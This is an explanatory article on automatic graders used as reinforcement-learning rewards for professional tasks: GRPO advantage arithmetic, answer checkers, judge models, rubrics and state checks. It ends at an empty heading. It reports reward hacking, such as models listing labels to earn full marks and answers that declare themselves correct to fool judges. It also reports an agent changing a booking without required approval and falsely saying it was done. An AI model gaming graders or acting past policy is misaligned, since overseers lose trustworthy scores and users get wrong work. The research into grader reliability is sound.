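# Automatic graders as training rewards in medicine, law, finance and code: where they are reliable and where they mislead

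## How a grader's score trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by trial and error. The model attempts a task several times, and a program called the grader scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key, or a second language model that checks the attempt against a physician's checklist.

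Researchers first developed the method on mathematics and programming exercises, and laboratories now apply it to the work of doctors, lawyers, financial analysts and software engineers. No grader directly measures the intended quality of this work, meaning what those professionals want from it. A grader measures something easier to check that usually accompanies quality, such as the right figure, a passing test or a mention of the correct drug. Training raises the score, but whether the work also improves depends on how closely the score and quality remain correlated as the model changes.

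### One step of training

A training task consists of a prompt and a grader, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Many tasks also need an environment, meaning the files, software and actions available to the model. For example, fixing a bug requires a copy of the code, while a mathematics problem usually needs no environment.

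In each training step, the current model answers a prompt several times. Models choose their words with some randomness, so the answers differ. The grader scores each answer, and a formula turns the scores into an "advantage" for each one. This number determines whether the update makes that answer more or less likely, and by how much. The update changes the model's weights, so the next step starts from a slightly different model.

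The usual formula comes from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the score of one output, and the group is the set of outputs for the same prompt. An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces that network's estimate with the group's average score.

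Suppose a grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and accepts three outputs in a group of eight. The mean score is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, or 0.484. Each accepted output therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each rejected output gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The update makes the three accepted outputs more likely and the five rejected ones less likely. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an output gets the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in an accepted answer is reinforced as much as the good parts. Most implementations also limit how much a single update can change the model, and many add a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of it.

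If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this happens in 44% of groups of eight, based on the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems. People who build training tasks therefore spend a lot of effort getting the difficulty right. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

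### When one of the accepted answers is wrong

Suppose one of the three accepted outputs is wrong and the grader missed it. The formula still receives three ones and five zeros, so the wrong output gets +1.29, the same as the two correct ones.

An accurate grader would have passed only two outputs. The mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct output would have received +1.73 and every other output, including the one passed by mistake, −0.58. The single mistake therefore makes training reinforce a wrong output instead of discouraging it, and reduces the reinforcement of each correct output by about a quarter.

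Wrongly passing an output does more harm on hard prompts. If the model cannot yet solve a task and the grader passes one wrong output in eight, that output gets an advantage of +2.65. An accurate grader would have failed every output and left the model unchanged. Bay and Yearick proved that for pass/fail scores the whole update on a prompt scales with the group's standard deviation. The step here is therefore smaller than for an evenly split group (0.33 against 0.5), but all of it moves the model toward the error.

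In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) proved in an idealized setting that repeated GRPO updates raise the probability of success above that of the reference model, where success means whatever earns the reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) infer that GRPO also amplifies wrong answers if the grader accepts them. In full training runs, the result ranges from slower learning to collapse, and they think it depends mostly on whether the model can learn to produce the error.

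### The kinds of grader

| Grader | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The final answer, against an answer key | A company's five-year growth rate, from a copy of a financial data terminal |
| Test suite | What the submitted code does when small programs run it | A bug fix in a software project |
| State check | The files or records that the model leaves behind | A changed customer record in a copy of a sales database |
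| Judge model with a reference | Free text, against a reference answer | A diagnosis whose wording may differ from the key |
| Judge model with a rubric | Free text, against a list of weighted criteria | Advice to a patient, against criteria from physicians |

Answer checkers, test suites and state checks are ordinary programs. A judge model is a language model used as a grader, so it is far more flexible than these programs but has failings of its own. When it has a reference answer, it only needs to decide whether two texts agree. Grading with a rubric is more demanding. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, each of which a grader can check independently. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and an aggregation rule, typically a weighted sum,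 combines the verdicts into one score.

Rubric scores go into the same GRPO formula. In the strict sense, a verifiable reward comes from a check against something fixed in advance, such as an answer key or a test suite. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* points out that a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is just a verifiable reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calls rubric rewards "semi-verifiable", which is fair because the criteria are fixed but deciding whether an answer meets them takes judgment.

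Partial credit helps training by breaking ties between answers, though the finer scores aren't necessarily more accurate. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compared a pass/fail reward with a multi-part one for rewriting search queries. Scores differed within 6.5% of groups under pass/fail and within 44% under the multi-part reward, so the model could learn from far more of the prompts.

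### False positives, false negatives and the intended quality

A false positive occurs when the grader accepts an output, or credits a criterion, that it should have rejected. A false negative is the reverse. Gupta and Joshi give simple examples of both. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Some judge models approve a response that consists of nothing but a colon. (Measured error rates vary enormously from one grader to another.)

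False negatives and false positives both harm training. If one of the five rejected outputs in the worked example was actually right, it gets −0.77 where an accurate grader would have given it +1, and training steers the model away from a good answer. But the model gains nothing by repeating a false negative, and it can still earn the reward by writing the answer in a form that passes. A false positive rewards a bad output. If the model can learn to produce it at will, it is an exploitable error, and training will tend to make it more frequent. The result is reward hacking, where the score rises without the intended improvement in quality. This is the main concern of people who build training tasks. One told Barber and Denain in an interview that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked".

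In these definitions, what the grader "should have" done depends on what the designer wants to reward. If a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, a grader that accepts it is correct when the designer wanted only the answer, but it has produced a false positive when the designer wanted sound reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi note. In medicine it is hard to avoid requiring sound reasoning, because a clinical decision emerges from a series of questions, tests and interpretations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that a grader that checks only the final action can reward a model whose procedure would fail as soon as the case changed. In software, a researcher told Barber and Denain, many different patches pass the same tests, and some make better engineering trade-offs than others. The test suite gives them all the same score, although the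 difference matters to a maintainer.

A grader can apply its criteria without error and still fail to measure the intended quality, because the criteria leave something out. Gupta and Joshi distinguish wrong verdicts from badly specified criteria, and observe that a better judge model fixes only the wrong verdicts. Anyone considering paying for a stronger judge should first check which problem they have.

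### From competition mathematics to paid work

Before RLVR, most reinforcement learning on language models used a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. These networks also learn unintended preferences, such as for length or formatting, which a model in training can learn to exploit. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO in February 2024, still used a learned reward model to score answers.

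In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (November 2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, made up of mathematics problems and instructions whose constraints a program could check. Their smallest model's score on a set of grade-school mathematics problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Adding the old reward model's scores to the new reward made the results worse. Models that drifted further from their starting point typically scored lower on average across other tests.

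The method became famous two months later with *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which combined GRPO with answer keys, test cases and an equally weighted reward for correct formatting. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The researchers avoided learned reward models for this work because they had seen models hack them in large training runs.

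People believed verifiable rewards were hard to game largely because a fixed rule has no accidental preferences to exploit. Some researchers went further. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey which held that a model cannot trick a compiler. Even if that is true, somebody still has to write the tests, and tests cover only what their author thought of.

Guo and colleagues conceded that reliable rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and much professional work is writing. Laboratories have trained models on such work anyway, and money is a large part of the reason. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable, and that office work fits. Another said mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Demand for tasks has also grown sharply. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier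 LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training (the initial training on text) for DeepSeek-R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model from October 2026.

No profession has enough experts to mark outputs by hand at the rate training requires, so laboratories pay them to produce training material instead. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the start-up Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day for training data. An expert writes a rubric once, and a judge model can then apply it thousands of times.

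### Grading to measure and grading to reward

A grader can evaluate a finished model or supply the reward for one in training, and its errors have different effects in each role. In an evaluation, false positives inflate the reported result but do not teach the model to produce more of them. In training, each grade helps shape the outputs the grader scores next, so an error rate measured before training may not hold halfway through.

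A long training run also gives a model many chances to find a loophole in the grader. The run behind the AIME result had 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million graded outputs. A loophole that one output in 100,000 hits by chance would come up around fifty times even without reinforcement, and each hit receives a positive advantage in any group that includes a rejected output.

Developers can overfit to an evaluation too, by keeping whichever version of the model scores best. To guard against this, Lambert and colleagues held back a separate set of tests and did not look at its scores during development. But developers make only a limited number of these choices, while training on a grader's score uses millions of graded attempts.

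Rubrics in the professions started out as evaluation tools and only later, as Chen and colleagues recount, became training signals. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, is now used for both. Plesner and colleagues trained models on 3,600 of its tasks and reserved others for evaluation. Cheaper models supplied the training reward, and three frontier models, too expensive to use in training, scored the results. On a sample of HealthBench tasks, the most expensive of the three cost $133.20 per thousand tasks, against 45 cents for one of the cheaper judges. Neither kind of judge is always right. The trained model was never rewarded for the frontier judges' scores, so those scores are better evidence than the training reward. But Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that different judges may share biases, and a model that exploits a shared bias would score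 higher with both.

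## Which professional tasks can be graded automatically

Checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and it makes automatic grading practical. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. In one of Wei's examples, anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is healthy. Professional work contains both kinds of task, often within one assignment, so it makes more sense to classify individual tasks than whole professions.

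### Five questions to ask of a task

1. Is there one right answer that competent people agree on? Two professionals working separately should reach it. They only have to agree on the result. Programmers may write different patches for a bug and still agree on how the repaired program should behave.
2. Does anyone know the answer at grading time? Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, points out that training problems can come with privileged information that is missing when the model is in use. A contract that a lawyer has already marked up is therefore a good training task, even though the model will later read contracts that nobody has marked. Preparing such answers is expensive. Chan, Kalmath and colleagues needed domain experts to write 506 examples of database queries that answer questions about financial data. The prepared answers can also be wrong: Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of database-query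 tasks in which 62% had annotation errors.
3. Can a program check it? A program can compare numbers, passages and database records, and it can run code. It can't tell whether a letter would reassure a frightened patient.
4. Does the check cover everything the user wants? A useful exercise is to imagine an output that passes the check and then list what the user could still complain about.
5. How soon does the real outcome arrive? Wei wants a check to take seconds. A patient's recovery, a court's ruling or an investment's return usually comes too late to serve as the reward, and each depends on much besides the model's answer. Outcomes can still show, months later, whether the grader was any good.

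If the answers to the first three questions are all yes, an ordinary program can grade the task. It can compare a value or a passage with an answer key, run a test suite on code, or check the state of records that the model changes. If no program can check the work, a judge model can grade it with a rubric, provided that experts can write down in advance what a good answer must contain and other experts would accept their list. If experts recognize good work only when they see it, or still disagree after discussing it, they should do the grading themselves. The fourth question shows whether to split the task, and the fifth shows how long a bad grader could go unnoticed.

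| Task | Agreed answer? | Known in time? | Can a program check it? | What the check leaves out | Real outcome | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: dose of a named drug for a given weight and kidney function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether the drug suits the patient | Hours to days | Key |
| Medicine: order blood tests in a records system | Yes, under a protocol | Yes | Yes | Whether the tests were worth doing | Days | State check |
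| Medicine: triage reply to a patient's message | Mostly on urgency, not on wording | Partly | No | Tone, and questions nobody listed | Hours to weeks | Rubric |
| Medicine: whether to stop treatment near the end of life | No | No | No | Nearly everything | Weeks to months | Expert only |
| Law: extract the termination clause from a contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether another clause changes its effect | Only in a dispute | Key |
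| Law: work out a filing deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether to file at all | On the day | Key |
| Law: review a contract against a client's standard terms | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Which departures are worth a fight | Months to years | Rubric |
| Law: advise a client whether to settle | No | No | No | Nearly everything | Months to years | Expert only |
| Finance: revenue figure from a filing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether it is the relevant figure | Already public | Key |
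| Finance: query a database to answer a precise question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether it was the right question | At once | Key |
| Finance: post a correcting entry in a ledger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Why the error arose | Next audit | State check |
| Finance: investment memo | On the figures only | Partly | Partly | Whether the argument holds | Months to years | Rubric, with a key for the figures |
| Code: fix a reported bug | On behavior, not on the patch | Yes | Yes | Readability, untested side effects | Days to months | Tests |
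| Code: speed up a function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Readability | At once | Tests and a timer |
| Code: move customer records to a new database layout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Downtime, ease of reversal | Hours to days | State check |
| Code: redesign a system | No | No | Only that old behavior survives | Ease of later changes | Years | Expert only, with tests as a minimum |

These placements are judgments, and a small change to a task can change where it belongs. The dose calculation can be graded against an answer key because the prompt names the drug. If the model also has to choose the drug, physicians may disagree about the right answer, and the task comes closer to needing a rubric. Each profession has tasks near both ends of this range, and clients usually pay most for the ones that only an expert can grade.

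### Formal proof: the best case

The fourth question matters even where a program checks every step. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so proving a given statement in Lean is about as verifiable as a task can be.

A proof checker's kernel certifies only the formal statement and can't determine whether that statement means what its author intended. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) separates this question from whether the statement follows from the axioms and whether the checking software is sound.

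*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, and a machine-checked certificate confirmed the defect in 398 cases. These counts are not error rates, because many problems appear in several variants. Some defects make a problem impossible. In one case, the source's solution to an equation had two variables swapped, so the formal statement was false and no model could earn the reward. Others make a problem trivial. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and a proof of a few lines will pass without using the intended mathematics.

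Contradictory conditions in a formal statement are easy to miss. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals that looked faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but a review of the proof found that two of its conditions could not both be true. The project now replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion. Builders of other graders can use a similar check, for example by running a test suite on an empty patch.

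With enough effort, people can ensure that a formal statement means what they intend. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. People therefore had to read only the statement, not the 17 million lines. A training set for law or medicine may contain thousands of answer keys and rubrics that each need the same kind of reading, and few of them will be read that carefully.

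### State checks and the ThinkingBox result

Much office work ends in a changed record, such as a refund, a new booking or an updated insurance claim, so a grader can check the record itself (a state check). ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment for agents (models that act through software tools), uses such checks. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveler who wants a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty. A grader that read only the reply might mark the task as done.

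Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same database. A second model plays the customer and gives details only when the agent asks for them. At the end, a program runs the checks for that task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the score as a product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each c is 1 if its check passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the whole score 0. The checks cover what should have changed and what should not have, such as another customer's record. They don't cover the steps the agent took, so an agent can read the support ticket first or retry a failed search and still pass.

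Li and colleagues used this score as the GRPO reward for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. They ran it 20 times on each of 507 business tasks outside the training set. The share of successful attempts rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, each with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5, reached 66.50%.

Consistency improved more than the average. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the number of tasks the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 after training. In one task, a traveler asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, and company policy requires a manager to approve the change first. Before training, the model changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveler it was done. After training, it left the booking unchanged every time.

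The training took only 50 steps. It used 187 tasks that the untrained model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean developer community's account of the project. The number of test tasks that the model solved at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446, so training mostly made the model more dependable at work it could already do. Microsoft has not published the 187 tasks. The project's documentation states that it did not test the model on unfamiliar kinds of work, since the test tasks come from the same kinds of workflow as the training tasks.

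Only 30 of the 507 tasks include a check of the agent's final reply. On the other 477, an agent that updates every record correctly could pass even if it tells the customer something false.

State checks also take a lot of work to build. Microsoft's *Echoverse* explains that agents can't practice on live banking or health-record systems because every attempt would write to a real account, with no way to reset it. Someone has to build a working copy. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) reports that one such copy, a simulated world of apps called AppWorld, took about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 tests over 14 months. The paper proposes an easier method, in which a language model reads the transcript and infers what the final records would be. This avoids building the database, but the grader is then a judge model and makes the same kinds of mistakes as other judge models.

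### Wei's verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei considers a task verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

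The main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so we can't tell from the record how much of the progress came from verifiability.

The ThinkingBox results are a somewhat better test because similar database checks grade every domain. Li and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose success rate rose from 19.90% to 41.89% on retail tasks but only from 1.15% to 2.36% on IT support inside a bank. This is probably because GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce when a model almost never succeeds, though the mix of training tasks may also have mattered. Ease of training therefore depends on both the check and the model's existing ability. Wei's condition that a task be solvable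 allows for this, but anyone planning a training run needs to know that ability in advance.

Training also works on tasks that are harder to verify. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained a model in a simulated customer-support job and scored it on expert-written criteria. The model's pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Mercor (2026), which sells training data, reports that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labeled tasks nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's own test of professional work. A later model, trained on roughly 2,000 tasks, came first in corporate law. These gains are consistent with the idea that less verifiable tasks are harder to train on but still trainable. However, they show only that the models got better at meeting the tests' criteria, not whether a law firm's partners would sign the work.

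For most of the tasks in the table, the hardest requirement to meet is that the grader's results track the quality of the work. A test suite for a bug fix runs in seconds, and a laboratory can run thousands at once, but a bad test suite is just as fast and as easy to run at scale. Verifier's law therefore predicts which scores will rise more reliably than it predicts whether the work will improve.

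### Splitting a mixed task

Nearly every check in the table misses part of the task, so the usual remedy is to split the task and check the parts separately. In Microsoft's quiet-room example, a database comparison checks the booking and the support ticket. The agent should also warn the traveler that the hotel can't promise a quiet room. Because there are many good ways to word that warning, a judge model checks only whether the reply says the preference is subject to availability. This leaves much less room for error than asking the judge to rate the service.

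An investment memo is harder to split into parts that can be graded separately. A program can compare each figure with the filing it came from and redo the arithmetic. A judge model can use a rubric to check whether the memo covers the risks that experts listed. An analyst still has to judge whether the assumptions are sensible and whether the company is worth its price, and the designer should record that part as ungraded. If the designer instead rewards something a program can measure, such as the length of the section on risks, a model will learn to write long sections on risks.

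Rewarding only the checkable part of a task can also make the rest worse. Suppose a model drafts eight memos, four of which have every figure right, and the only grader is an answer key for the figures. Those four each get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, regardless of their arguments. Training then makes a worthless argument more likely if the memo's figures are all right, and an excellent argument less likely if one figure is misread. The arguments may still improve if the model's careful arguments tend to come with accurate figures, but if the two compete for space, the arguments can get worse while the score rises.

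Gupta and Joshi describe logic problems in which models were supposed to find a general rule for sorting examples into classes, but the checker tested only the labels they gave. After training, one model listed labels case by case on up to 74% of the hard problems instead of finding the rule. Such a list can earn full marks, but it can't be used to classify new examples. A triage model rewarded only for the right urgency level could fail similarly, by giving the correct level in a reply that frightens the patient or leaves out when to call an ambulance. Neither fault would lower its score, so a clinician has to read some of the replies.

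## Checking an answer against a key

Even when a task has one agreed answer, such as a dose or a filing deadline, people can write that answer in many ways, and a checker has to recognize them all. In mathematics, common checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but regularly reject right ones. Outside mathematics, they reject far more right answers.

### How an answer checker works

A model usually writes several paragraphs of reasoning, so the program first has to extract the answer. Developers typically tell the model to put it in a fixed place, such as a box at the end, and the program copies whatever is there. If the model writes the right answer anywhere else, it gets no reward. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the extraction method can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

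The program then normalizes the answer and the key by removing differences that shouldn't matter. It might delete spaces and currency signs, make all letters lowercase, and turn "1,200" into "1200".

Finally, it compares the two. One of the four checkers tested in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) makes up to three comparisons. It accepts the answer if it matches the key character for character. Otherwise, it tries to read both as numbers and accepts the answer if they differ by no more than 0.01%. If that fails too, it uses algebra software to test whether they are the same expression.

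Professional answers often need knowledge that none of these comparisons contain:

| Key | Model's answer | Is it right? | What a simple checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Yes | Rejects it as a string, accepts it as a number |
| acetaminophen | Tylenol | Yes | Rejects it without a list of brand names |
| $1.2m | 1,200 thousand | Yes, if the question asks for dollars | Rejects it unless it converts "m" and "thousand" |
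| π/4 | 45° | Yes, for an angle | Rejects it unless it converts degrees |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | Not for an exact count | Accepts it with a tolerance of 0.01% |
| pneumonia | pneumonia is unlikely | No | Accepts it if it searches for the key anywhere in the answer |

Making a checker more lenient reduces false negatives but can add false positives. A checker that ignores units so that "5" matches "5 mg" will also accept "5 g", a thousandfold overdose. Percentage tolerances cause a similar problem because they allow a larger absolute error on a larger number. Xin's three-stage checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it judged when the key was 10,000 or more. That leniency is harmless for a rounded revenue figure but wrong for an invoice number. With a tolerance of 1%, the checker would accept the year 2004 when the key is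 2024. Designers therefore need to set the tolerance for each question, and for many questions it should be zero.

Another lenient rule is to accept any answer that contains the key. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a reward for short medical answers that applies this rule after normalizing both texts. The rule helps when the model adds a few harmless words, but it also accepts an answer that lists every plausible diagnosis, and a model could easily learn to write such lists. For tasks that call for a list, the paper uses a different reward, which gives more credit the closer the right diagnosis is to the top.

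### How often checkers are wrong

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, so false negatives lower it.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision and recall of three widely used checkers on problems from four mathematics datasets. It treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and two people who marked a sample of 1,000 agreed with them closely. Each checker's precision was at least 0.99, and average recall ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. On a general science dataset that also covers subjects such as finance, precision was still at least 0.98, but recall was only 0.35 to 0.58, so even the best checker rejected 42% of the right answers. In mathematics, recall also fell as the models being graded got stronger, because they solved harder problems whose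 answers were more complicated to match.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined only rejected answers. They had a model attempt a large collection of mathematics problems and kept about 226,000 answers that a common checker had marked wrong. Two other language models agreed that 38.5% of these were right. The researchers read 200 of the answers both models had accepted and disagreed with the models on one. Ordinary language in the answer or the key caused the most wrong rejections, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality.

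This 38.5% is a share of the rejections, not of the right answers, so recall could still be fairly high. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. A checker with perfect precision and a recall of 0.93 rejects the 100 wrong answers and 63 of the right ones, so 39% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model had got only 500 right, about 7% would be mistakes. As the model improves, a larger share of the checker's rejections are mistakes, even if its recall doesn't change.

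Xin found a way to audit checkers without anyone having to mark answers. The method rewrites a key in ways that can't change its meaning, such as adding a period at the end, so any rejection must be a mistake. Xin tested four checkers on rewrites of 4,990 keys, 2,000 of them artificial. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Two were configurations of the same software library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

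Real models don't produce these rewrites equally often, so the percentages don't measure how often each checker would fail in training, but they suggest that many failures are easy to fix. A designer can run the same test on a few hundred of their own keys, adding rewrites that matter in the profession, such as brand names or "thousand" for "000".

Xin's three-stage checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but was right about all the others. A training program needs to record such crashes separately, because a crash scored as zero looks the same as a wrong answer. *CompassVerifier* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its test set for judge models, which labels answers correct, incorrect or invalid.

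### Using a judge model to compare answers

Better rules can't cover every subject. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematics exam problems and 45.4% of questions from a wide range of subjects had a single numerical answer that rules could check. For the rest, they used a judge model with a reference answer.

The starting data was 638,000 college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, chemistry, psychology and economics, with the multiple-choice options removed and the expert-written right answer kept as the reference. A judge model reads the question, the reference and the last step of the trained model's solution, then outputs yes or no. The reward is either this verdict or a "soft" score, roughly the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, so the method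 can work even in subjects where the judge is weak.

Two judges, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, gave very similar verdicts. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 on the other subjects. They could still share mistakes. Because running the larger judge on every attempt takes a lot of compute, Su and colleagues used 160,000 of its verdicts to train a much smaller judge with 7 billion parameters.

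They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had answered 15.0% of the multi-subject test questions correctly. Rewards from a simple rule raised this to 24.2–26.3%, depending on the training algorithm, and soft scores from the small judge raised it to 29.0–31.2%. In a further experiment, enlarging the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions raised accuracy from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge's yes-or-no verdicts but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule.

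The comparison somewhat favors the judge. The rule only looked for the exact reference text inside the answer, which is cruder than the better checkers in Huang and colleagues' audit. The small judge had also learned from the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that marked the final test, so some of the gain may come from answers that Qwen2.5-72B happens to accept. Still, the rule-trained model collapsed badly enough that a designer should hesitate to use such a crude rule on free-text answers.

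Applying the rules first and sending only the rejected answers to a judge uses less computation. Huang and colleagues tried this in mathematics with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters. Average recall rose from 0.93 to 0.96, while precision fell from over 0.99 to 0.98. The judge itself was less reliable than these averages suggest. Most of the answers sent to it were wrong, because the rules had already accepted most of the right ones, and about a third of the answers it accepted should have stayed rejected.

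Judge models tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on 500 mathematics problems in which a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones.

Newer judges do much better on ordinary answers. *DocScope* (2026), a test of how well models understand long documents, compared several judges with human markers on 150 answers, and every judge agreed with the humans more than 96% of the time. The best one made four mistakes, which is too few to tell which kinds of wrong answer it tends to accept.

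Answers may become unusual during training, so Huang and colleagues also tested judges on deliberately bad ones, including stray symbols, gibberish and openings that declare the answer correct. One kind of bad answer fooled a small judge 77.9% of the time. Larger judges were usually harder to fool. Two judges that output a verdict directly, without writing out their reasoning, accepted the main types of bad answer at most 1.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues think this is partly because a misleading answer has no intermediate reasoning to influence. A designer choosing a judge for this role should probably start with one that gives only a verdict.

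### Exam questions as rewards

Multiple-choice exams avoid nearly all of these matching problems, since a program only has to compare two letters. Medical licensing exams and the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam also have professionally written answer keys, so they are a tempting source of rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes Med-RLVR, a project that trained a small model on multiple-choice clinical questions. The model was more accurate than models trained on example answers.

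Marking multiple-choice answers against a key is reliable, but a correct letter is weak evidence of sound reasoning. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. In a group of eight guesses, at least one will be right 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), and GRPO will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the correct guess. Guesses at a free-text diagnosis match the key far less often.

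*Gazal-R1* (2025) reports this problem in a medical model whose GRPO training used only multiple-choice questions. Complex cases often had simple, guessable answers, so the model could learn to answer correctly without mastering the clinical logic.

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared training a model on the same medical questions with and without four answer options. In the multiple-choice version, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The experiment rewarded answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts rather than a key, so training against a key won't necessarily collapse in this way. But the explanation applies to both methods: with only four options, different faulty arguments often lead to the same letter. The paper proposes scoring the reasoning by its weakest step, so that fluent passages can't make up for a bad inference. That requires a grader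 for reasoning, which is much harder to build than one that compares letters.

Exam scores are also weak evidence of how a model would handle an open consultation, because an exam question supplies the relevant findings and guarantees that one of the options is right. A patient or client gives a partial account. The professional has to work out whether the problem is the one described and what to ask, and a multiple-choice reward doesn't train a model to ask questions.

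Removing the multiple-choice options makes the task much harder. Qwen2.5-72B answered 22.6% of Su and colleagues' converted questions correctly, less than the 25% that guessing among four options would average. Part of the difficulty may come from questions that make little sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is true?". Those questions are worth removing before converting an exam into free-text training questions.

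### Wrong keys and outdated keys

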